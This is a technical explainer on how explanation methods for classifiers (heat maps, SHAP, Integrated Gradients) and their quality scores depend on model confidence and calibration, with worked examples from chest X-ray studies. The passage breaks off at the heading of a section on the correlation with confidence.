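# How the quality of explanations varies with a model's confidence

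## What confidence and explanation quality mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, to one of several classes. Most classifiers attach a probability to the class they pick, and that probability is the usual measure of their confidence. Large neural networks don't output reasons for their predictions, so researchers have built explanation methods, which take a prediction and indicate the parts of the input it was based on. For an image, the explanation is usually a heat map. People who check a classifier's work often have only the probability and the explanation, and studies disagree on whether they can judge the quality of the explanation from the probability.

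Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray and finds "pneumonia, 93%" beside a heat map that highlights the lower right lung. Although the number is high, she can conclude very little from it alone about whether the highlighted area marks the disease.

Real displays look much like this. In *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the commercial product Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 525 X-rays from patients with fever and a very low white-cell count. One 68-year-old woman's X-ray, which had a hazy patch in the upper right lung, got a score of 84% and a heat map. A CT scan from the same day showed matching lesions. Three of five radiologists had spotted the patch unaided, and all five spotted it with the software. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Among Readers* describes a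 later, FDA-approved version that marks ten kinds of abnormality in the same style.

The 84% was a score for pulmonary infiltrate (a shadow on the lung), which is not quite the same as pneumonia. The software draws a heat map only when the score reaches 15%. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the map's colour encodes the score, red for high and blue for low. The network produces the map directly, and the developers trained it partly pixel by pixel, according to *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*. The map is therefore a second prediction, about where the abnormality lies. Most heat maps in the research literature come from a separate method, run after the first prediction to show what that prediction depended on.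 The radiologist can't tell the two kinds of map apart by looking.

### From scores to confidence

A classifier with two classes typically computes a single score $z$ and turns it into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad\text{or, the other way round,}\qquad z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score $z$ is the log-odds. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2.59 gives 93%, and a score of 4.6 gives 99%. Evidence adds up on this scale, which is why many explanation methods use it. The percentage scale compresses differences near 100%. Going from 93% to 99% takes about 2 units of log-odds, compared with 2.59 for going from 50% to 93%.

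With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class, and the softmax function raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total. Say the scores are 4.0 for pneumonia, 1.0 for fluid around the lung and 0.3 for a normal chest. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.35, which add up to 58.67, so the probabilities are 93%, 5% and 2%. The confidence is the largest probability, 93%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the available classes, so even a photograph of a cat would be classified as some mixture of pneumonia, fluid and normal.

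The margin is the distance between the model's output and the threshold at which the decision would change. If the threshold is 50%, the margin of a 93% prediction is 2.59 in log-odds. If a hospital acts on any prediction above 15%, which has a log-odds of −1.73, the same prediction has a margin of 4.32. Confidence and margin rise and fall together if the threshold is fixed, but a study that reports one has not necessarily reported the other.

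Whether 93% means a 93% chance of being right is a matter of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, this expected calibration error came to 16.53%. The network was overconfident, and Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism: once a network classifies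 nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce its loss by pushing the probabilities higher.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant $T$ before the softmax. In the example above, $T=2$ turns the scores into 2.0, 0.5 and 0.15, and the probabilities into 72%, 16% and 11%. Pneumonia still comes first because dividing by a positive constant can't change which score is largest. Fitting $T$ on held-out data cut the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Temperature scaling is also useful in experiments because it changes the confidence without changing the predicted class.

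The 2017 finding that modern networks are overconfident does not hold for all newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models keep their calibration far better than older ones when the test images differ from the training images, and that one family, ConvNeXt, is underconfident. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore has to be checked for that model. Hwang and colleagues checked the chest X-ray software and found that its scores overstated the probability of pneumonia. Part of that gap may come from comparing a score for infiltrates with a diagnosis of pneumonia, but either way, a score of 93% would not have meant a 93% chance of pneumonia. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, about seven in every hundred cases scored at 93% would be wrong, and those seven would have the same score as the rest.

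### Two reasons for being unsure

A model may be unsure because the data are noisy or because it has learned too little. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is at 50% on both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. Uncertainty about the coin is called aleatoric, or data noise, and uncertainty about the word is called epistemic. A single softmax output does not distinguish them, and it can also be high on unfamiliar inputs. The paper shows two test photographs that a well-known image network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%.

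The common way to separate the two is to train several models and see whether they agree. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a clean picture of this. If every member of the ensemble is undecided, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the members are each confident but in different classes, it is epistemic. Take ten models and a yes-or-no question. Ten answers of 50% average to 50%, and so do five answers of 99% and five of 1%. The usual formula for the epistemic part subtracts the average uncertainty of the members from the uncertainty of their average:

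$$H(\bar q)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(q_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $q_m$ is the output of member $m$ and $\bar q$ is the average output. The ten undecided models get 0 bits. The split ensemble gets 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in practice than in theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that researchers use the two terms in different senses. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) notes that a change in image quality, which might seem to be only noise, can also make the members of an ensemble disagree if it makes the image less like those some of them were trained on.

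Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges this definition with a case in which all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are random, but the question concerns another region, where a hidden fact fixes the label. More examples from the first region teach the model nothing about the second, though a single example from the second would answer the question. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, or can merely reflect the models' random initialization. The sensible working definition is therefore uncertainty from too little *relevant* training data, with ensemble disagreement as a rough and sometimes misleading estimate of it.

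### How the explanation methods work

Most of the relevant methods are attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to the prediction. For images, the heat map drawn from those numbers is called a saliency map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and gives their formulas in a common notation, where $f(x)$ is the model's score on input $x$.

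A gradient map is the simplest kind of explanation. For each pixel $x_i$, it takes the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the score $f$, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off around the input.

Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way from there to the real one:

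$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the features as players who join a team one at a time, records how much the score changes when each one joins, and averages these changes over all possible orders. In practice it approximates that average, because the number of possible teams doubles with each added feature.

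Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline. If the score is in log-odds and the baseline is at 50%, the attributions for the 93% X-ray must total 2.59, whether or not they are good. This is one way a quality score can depend on confidence by construction.

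LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Grad-CAM works only on networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. It takes the pattern maps from a late layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them up. The result is a smooth heat map with much lower resolution than the image. A counterfactual is a minimally altered input that would have got a different prediction, rather than an attribution. An example is "the model would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been £4,000 higher".

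These methods can explain the same prediction differently even when they all work correctly. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as its baseline, Integrated Gradients gives half the credit to each feature. With (1, 0) as its baseline, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changed. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the change from different starting points. The model's output is 1 in both cases, so its confidence gives no reason to prefer either explanation. The differences can be large on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

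### What makes an explanation good

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The metrics used in research on confidence mostly belong to three families, which measure quite different things.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. The standard procedure is the deletion test: rank the features by attribution, remove them from the top down, run the model again after each step, and record how far the output falls. As a formula, with $x_{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals, the score is the average drop

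$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\big].$$

If blanking the tenth of the X-ray that the heat map marks brightest lowers the model's confidence from 93% to 30%, and blanking a random tenth lowers it only to 92%, the map pointed at something the model relied on. But Dembinsky and colleagues warn that removing a feature may change nothing when another feature carries the same information, so a faithful map could score badly when pneumonia shows in both lungs.

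Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers often express it as a Lipschitz bound, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$. To estimate it around one X-ray, they add small perturbations and take the worst ratio of change in the map to change in the image. A low value is good, up to a point. A method that returned the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable and worthless.

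Researchers measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a human expert's judgment. For example, a radiologist outlines the diseased area, the researcher takes the part of the heat map above some brightness as a second area, and the score is their overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the heat map highlights 300 pixels, the radiologist marks 200 and they share 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. Comparison with a known right answer is the most popular strategy in the field, accounting for 119 of the references that Dembinsky and colleagues collected. When the right answer is a human annotation, the comparison tends to measure plausibility even if the researcher set out to measure faithfulness.

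The difference between the two is easy to see when a model has learned the wrong thing. A classifier might recognise pneumonia by a metal marker in the corner of the film, because the hospital whose technicians place it there treats the sickest patients. A faithful heat map would highlight the marker. It would have zero overlap with the radiologist's outline, but she needs this map because it shows that the classifier relies on the marker.

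Experiments have also found the opposite failure, a map that is plausible but unfaithful. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network, produces crisp, convincing pictures. Sarpong and Commey recount that when researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, the pictures looked much the same. Replacing the weights erased what the network had learned, so the pictures can't have been showing it.

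If the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, the classifier may have relied on something irrelevant, which would give the radiologist reason to doubt the 93%. Or the classifier may be fine and the explanation method at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person looking at the map can't tell which. A map that highlights the right place doesn't prove the classifier is sound either, since the method may have produced a sensible picture of a flawed model.

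### Three separate questions

People who ask whether explanations are "better when the model is confident" tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether explanation quality rises with confidence. To find out, a researcher picks a measure of quality, scores the explanations for a large set of X-rays, and checks whether the scores rise with the model's confidence. The answer may depend on the measure, since overlap with the radiologist's outline could increase while stability decreases.

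Another question is whether the explanation reveals the model's confidence. To test this, the researcher hides the 93% and measures how well a person or another program can recover it from the heat map alone. The commercial software passes trivially because its designers chose the colours to match the score. Passing has no bearing on the explanation's quality, since the colours would match the score even if the heat map highlighted the wrong lung.

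The radiologist most needs to know whether the explanation helps her find errors when she already has the model's confidence. If a calibrated model gives 93% confidence to each of a hundred X-rays, about seven of its predictions will be wrong, and the score can't identify which. The heat maps can help her find them only if those for the wrong predictions differ from the rest in a way she can detect without knowing the true diagnosis. Deletion and stability tests don't require the diagnosis. Measuring overlap with an expert's outline does, unless the expert can draw the outline without knowing the diagnosis.

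If map quality rose with confidence and depended on nothing else, the answer to the first question would be yes, but the answer to this one would be no, because all hundred maps would be equally good and checking them would add nothing to the confidence score. Conversely, average quality could be the same at every confidence level and still be lower for errors than for correct predictions within each level.

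Studies of working radiologists rarely separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a confidence score. Hong and colleagues gave five trainees the same software with three displays: an outline with the score printed beside it, a colour-coded heat map, and both together. With both, the trainees caught 71.5% of the abnormal X-rays, against 68.2% with the outline and score. The software alone caught 84.6%, but with more false alarms, so the trainees evidently overruled many correct detections. Every display included a location and a score in some form, so the results can't show how much the trainees relied on each.

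## How to measure the relation, and how a measure can create it

Most faithfulness scores are computed from the model's output, and so is the model's confidence. These scores can therefore rise or fall with confidence even when all the explanations are equally good. The effect is easiest to see in a model simple enough that its correct explanations are not in dispute.

### A model with known explanations

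Suppose a classifier has two classes and three features. Its log-odds are the sum of the three features' contributions, and a missing feature contributes zero. The correct attribution for each feature is then its contribution, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return exactly when the baseline is an empty input. We can explain three inputs with these correct attributions and run the first step of the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked feature from each input.

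| Input | Contributions | Log-odds | Probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.045 | 3 |
| B | 3, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.612 | 3 |
| C | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.135 | 1.5 |

Measured in probability, B's explanation looks almost 14 times as faithful as A's. A's explanation scores low even though nothing is wrong with it, because the model still has 3 units of log-odds after losing its strongest evidence, which is enough for a probability of 95%. A researcher with many inputs like A and B would conclude that explanations get worse as confidence rises.

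Switching to log-odds makes A and B equal, but the measure still depends on confidence. Input C is A with every contribution halved. Its explanation is just as good, yet its log-odds fall by half as much. A researcher with many inputs like A and C would wrongly conclude that explanations get better as confidence rises. This happens because the contributions must add up to the log-odds, a property called completeness, so the log-odds of a confident prediction tend to have further to fall.

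Counting changes of class doesn't remove the effect of confidence either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often removing words flips the predicted class, instead of how far the probability moves. This avoids the compression near 100%, but the result depends on the margin. B flips after one removal. A and C keep their class until the last feature is removed, and even then their probability only falls to 50%.

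The same thing happens with real images. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) explained 300 detections by a fixed pedestrian detector in each of two sets of driving footage, PIE and JAAD. The main explanation method, D-RISE, covers random parts of the image to find which ones the detector's response depends on. Florez-Zela then ran the deletion test on the pixels and measured the area under the response curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful explanation. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. The corresponding averages in JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161. Taken at face value, these results mean that explanations were much less faithful for the most confident detections than for the least confident.

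But the curve starts at the detector's response to the intact image, and that response was also much higher for the confident detections. Dividing the average area in PIE by the average starting response gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for the three groups, with no clear trend. The same rough check on JAAD gives 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22, so some increase may remain there. Across all 600 detections, the rank correlation between the area and the starting response was 0.76. It was 0.74 for EigenCAM, a method that works quite differently, so the correlation is more likely to come from the deletion score than from D-RISE.

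The apparent effect of confidence can reverse with a trivial choice between reporting the response that remains along the deletion curve and reporting the drop. Suppose deletion halves the model's response on average, whatever the confidence. A prediction that starts at 0.9 has an average of 0.45 left and an average drop of 0.45, while one that starts at 0.4 has 0.20 left and a drop of 0.20. The unsure prediction's explanation scores better by the response left, where lower is better, but the confident prediction's explanation scores better by the drop, where higher is better.

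Insertion, the reverse of deletion, has its own bias. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as a test that starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance and averages the class score along the way. A higher average counts as better, and the curve ends at the model's full confidence, so confident predictions start with an advantage.

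### Comparing with the best and the random ranking

The remedy is to compare each drop with the drops that other rankings of the features would have produced on the same input. Let $D$ be the drop for the explanation, $D_{\text{best}}$ the largest drop that any ranking could achieve and $D_{\text{random}}$ the average drop for random rankings. The normalised score is

$$\frac{D-D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{best}}-D_{\text{random}}}.$$

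Removing a random feature from A lowers its log-odds by 2 on average, and removing the best one lowers them by 3. For B these drops are 1/3 and 3, and for C they are 1 and 1.5. All three explanations now score 1, as perfect explanations should, and a random ranking scores 0 on average.

Subtracting the random drop without dividing would not be enough, because the scores would still differ, with A at 1, B at 2.67 and C at 0.5. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a similar difference. It removes words starting with the least important, then repeats the process starting with the most important, and subtracts the area under one curve from the area under the other. A random ranking scores about zero, but the best possible score still varies between inputs.

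Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, make the most thorough case for normalising, though they were interested in comparing models and didn't study confidence. They use the worst ranking as the lower reference in place of a random one:

$$\frac{D-D_{\text{worst}}}{D_{\text{best}}-D_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $D$ is now the average drop over the whole deletion test. They show the need for it with two linear models that take the same four features and both output exactly 1.0. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Perfect explanations score 0.75 for the one and 0.90 for the other, because the second model gets most of its output from a single feature. So perfect explanations can get different scores even when the outputs are equal. If a model tends to be confident when one feature dominates, a plain deletion test will mistake that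 concentration for better explanations.

Edin and colleagues also measured how much the limits vary in practice. On short Yelp reviews, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. The limits varied between inputs to the same model too, and this second kind of variation can distort a comparison across confidence levels.

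Finding the best ranking takes a lot of computation, because even twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore build the order one word at a time and keep only the most promising candidates at each step. Five candidates were enough for most of their datasets, but the news articles needed a thousand. With five candidates, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

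The search is much easier if the best set of $n+1$ features always contains the best set of $n$. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that a single ranking is then best at every step, and that additive models meet this condition. The toy model is additive in log-odds, and its probability rises whenever its log-odds do, so the same ranking is best on both scales.

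Even after normalising, the choice of scale affects the scores of imperfect explanations. Suppose an explanation makes the same mistake on A and C, putting the second-best feature first. It scores 0 on both inputs in log-odds, but in probability it scores −0.26 on A and −0.12 on C, so the score again depends partly on confidence.

The denominator can also cause problems. If all features matter equally, the best ranking is no better than a random one and the score is undefined. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem with their measure in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the important words, retrained the model after each step, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. They then divided the result by the loss that would occur if performance fell immediately to its level with every word masked. When a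 model does well even with every word masked, that divisor is close to zero and the scores become erratic. The divisor is also not a true maximum, since *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports scores of 130% and 174% on the same measure. The method retrains on a whole dataset, so it gives no score for a single prediction and cannot be used to compare confident predictions with unsure ones.

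The best ranking sets an upper limit on the insertion score, but it may not be the most faithful explanation. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the rankings with the highest insertion scores, then disabled the internal channels that had supported the model's original prediction. Around 80% of the insertion score remained, so the model was reaching the right class from the partly restored images without relying on those channels.

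An alternative that takes less computation is to compare ranks within one input. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) blanks one window of an electrical signal at a time and checks whether windows with higher attributions cause bigger drops in probability. In the toy model, all three inputs get perfect scores on either scale, because ranks don't depend on the size of the drops. Like the deletion test, the method fails when two features carry the same evidence.

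### Gradients and the choice of output

Explanations themselves, and not only their scores, can depend on confidence. Differentiating the sigmoid function gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=\frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2}=p(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.197 for input B and 0.0025 for input A. The same small change in the log-odds therefore moves B's probability about 80 times as far as A's.

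With two classes, every feature's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same. A display that rescales each heat map to its own brightest pixel would hide the shrinkage. The factor matters when a study compares the size of gradients between inputs, as a stability test does. If the log-odds are a fixed weighted sum of the features, their gradient is the same everywhere, and a map of it is perfectly stable at any confidence. A map of the probability's gradient changes at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)\,|1-2p|$, which is 37 times as large for B as for A. The stability test would therefore rate the explanation of the confident prediction as far more stable, even though the model uses the same feature weights for both.

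With more than two classes, the choice of output can change the ranking as well. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax probability, which can be written as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. Take the X-ray with 93% for pneumonia, 5% for fluid and 2% for normal. Suppose the overall brightness of the film raises all three class scores by 2 per unit, while a hazy patch raises the pneumonia score by 1 and leaves the others alone. A gradient map of the pneumonia score ranks brightness first. For the probability, brightness gets 0.93 × (2 − 2) = 0, and the patch gets 0.93 × (1 − 0.93) = 0.065. The patch comes first because brightness helps every class equally and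 so does nothing to separate them.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM. Before the last step, which discards negative values, the heat map for a probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k),$$

where $E_k$ is the map for the score of class $k$. The probability map thus shows what separates the predicted class from its likeliest rivals, and it fades as the rivals' probabilities go to zero.

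Researchers disagree about whether to explain a model's class scores or its probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest class scores for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish when the model is confident, and probabilities for methods like Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the opposite in its tests. The Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities, and the integration-based methods did better on class scores.

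Class scores have a weakness too. Adding the same quantity to all of them doesn't change any probability, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this by adding a quantity that depends on one corner of a late layer of the network. This badly distorted the heat maps drawn from class scores but didn't change those drawn from probabilities.

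For plain gradients, explaining the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoids both problems. The gradient of the log-odds is the probability's gradient divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$. This division undoes the shrinkage without changing the ranking of the input features, and the map remains unaffected by anything added equally to all class scores.

### Average drop and increase in confidence

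Two popular scores for heat maps have confidence built into their definitions. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) credits both to Chattopadhay and colleagues. The researcher multiplies each image by its heat map, so that mainly the highlighted parts remain, and runs the model again. With $Y_i$ for the confidence on the full image and $O_i$ for the confidence in the same class on the masked one,

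$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},$$

and the increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which $O_i>Y_i$. A good explanation should have a low drop and a high rate of increase. Text researchers have a close relative called sufficiency, which *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) defines as the fall in probability when only the highlighted words remain.

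It's hard for a confident prediction to show an increase. Input A can rise by at most 0.0025, while B can rise by up to 0.269. The average drop divides by the original confidence, but this does little to correct for the compression of confidence near 100%. The explanations for A, B and C are all correct, but they score differently when each keeps only the top feature. A falls from 0.9975 to 0.953, a drop of 4.5%, and C falls from 0.953 to 0.818, a drop of 14.2%. B rises from 0.731 to 0.953 because the masking also removes the evidence against its class, so it gets a drop of zero and counts as an increase. B, the least confident, scores best, but A scores better than C even though A is more confident.

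Both scores also favour large maps. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates this with "Fake-CAM", a map that highlights the whole image except for the top-left corner. It explains nothing but scores almost ideally on both. If a network's heat maps spread out when it is confident, its average drop will improve for that reason alone. Combining several scores does not always solve the problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) examines a popular combination that includes the map's complexity, and reports that some uninformative maps still do well on both complexity and average drop.

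### Designing the study

The first step in studying the relation is to settle on a confidence score, because two reasonable choices can give different results for the same model. Florez-Zela had two such scores, the detector's confidence on the full video frame and its response on the cropped region where the explanation was made. Among the least confident third of detections, the full-frame confidence had almost no correlation with the deletion score, while the response on the crop had correlations of 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. A rank correlation, which replaces values with their positions in order, helps because in a two-class model it gives the same result for probabilities and log-odds, unlike an ordinary correlation.

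The researcher can then test the quality score on a toy model like the one above, using perfect and random explanations at several confidence levels, before applying it to a real network. If the score varies with confidence there, it will probably do so in the real study too, and needs to be normalised or replaced. Published experiments differ in this respect, and some of those on tabular data measure the effect of removing features in log-odds.

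Then the researcher has to decide which predictions to include. A study that covers only predictions above the usual threshold leaves out the low-confidence ones, and so most of the range of confidence. Florez-Zela lowered the detector's threshold to 0.001 to include weak detections, and drew equal numbers from the low, middle and high thirds of confidence. But the study included only detections that matched a real pedestrian, so it can't show what explanations of false alarms look like.

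Mixing classes can create a correlation that is absent within each class. Suppose a classifier detects enlarged hearts and small lung nodules, and the quality score is the explanation's overlap with a radiologist's outline. Four X-rays with enlarged hearts have confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 and overlaps of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7. Four with nodules have confidences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 and overlaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Within each class the correlation is zero, because the overlaps are the same at both confidence levels. Across all eight X-rays, the correlation is 0.8.

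The pooled correlation accurately describes the eight X-rays, but it is useless to a radiologist who can already see that the finding is a nodule. She would learn nothing more about the map from also knowing the model's confidence. The study should therefore report the correlation within each class as well as the pooled one, especially for the chest X-ray results.

Whether the prediction is correct can have the same effect. Suppose heat maps have an overlap of 0.6 when the prediction is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, whatever the confidence. If the model is calibrated, the average overlap is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58 at 95% confidence and 0.44 at 60% confidence. Quality rises with confidence overall, even though confidence makes no difference among the right predictions or among the wrong ones. These maps would also be very good at exposing errors, which the overall correlation wouldn't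 show. The researcher should measure the relation separately for right and wrong predictions.

Researchers also need to control for object size, because a coarse heat map overlaps more easily with a heart than with a nodule, and large objects may also be easier to recognise. Florez-Zela cropped each image to about three times the pedestrian's width and height, so every pedestrian filled roughly a ninth of the crop, but still lists size as a possible remaining confounder. Researchers can control for class, correctness or size by comparing matched groups or by including the variable in a regression.

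To learn whether explanations help to find errors, the researcher also needs to test the method on data that wasn't used to set it up. One suitable measure is the AUROC, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies to confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The researcher fits one rule that predicts errors from confidence alone and another that also uses the quality of the explanation, scored without the true label. The researcher then compares the two rules' AUROCs on new cases. If the second isn't higher, the explanations haven't helped to find errors.

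Ideally the new cases come from a different dataset. Florez-Zela grouped the detections by starting response and compared PIE with JAAD within each group. In the three middle groups, the average starting responses of the two datasets differed by at most 0.013, yet the area under the deletion curve was 0.034 to 0.048 larger in PIE. The differences remained significant after correcting for testing five groups. If the area above which an explanation counts as bad were chosen using JAAD, that cut-off would reject more explanations in PIE, even for equally strong detections.

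## Chest X-rays: heat maps and the location of disease

The idea that heat maps are better when predictions are confident comes mostly from one study of chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Their main conclusion was that the maps locate disease much less well than radiologists do, and Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the study as a warning. But the study also found that the maps tended to match the outlines better when the network gave the abnormality a higher probability. Much of that correlation may come from the way the study scored wrong predictions.

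### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

The networks were trained on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The training labels recorded which findings were present but not where they appeared on the X-ray, unlike the labels used to train the commercial software described earlier.

The test set had 668 other X-rays from 500 patients. The ten findings were an enlarged heart, a widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum), fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), fluid in the lung (edema), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), partial collapse of the lung (atelectasis), consolidation, lung opacity, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because doctors don't diagnose it from an X-ray alone.

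Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. We need this benchmark because experts disagree about where a hazy patch ends. The two groups agreed most on enlarged hearts, and even there their average overlap was 0.720. A heat map with an overlap of 0.6 could therefore be close to the best we can expect.

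Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods for making heat maps. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network architectures, and four more methods (Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation and Occlusion) on only one of them, DenseNet121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, and they analyzed confidence only for that combination. The classifier was an ensemble that averaged the probabilities and heat maps of several saved versions of the network.

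The study used two quality scores, both measuring plausibility. One was the overlap between the heat map and the outline, measured as intersection over union (IoU). To turn a heat map into an area, the researchers rescaled it to its own range and applied Otsu's method, which picks the brightness cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Because of the rescaling, a faint map from a low-confidence prediction doesn't score lower for being faint.

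The other score was the hit rate, the percentage of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The two scores can disagree. One map of a pleural effusion had an overlap of only 0.078 but counted as a hit, while another example had an overlap of 0.682 but counted as a miss.

On X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, the overlap of the Grad-CAM maps was on average 24.0% lower than the human benchmark, and their hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For atelectasis and consolidation, the maps had higher overlap than the benchmark radiologists, but not a higher hit rate.

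### The correlation with confidence

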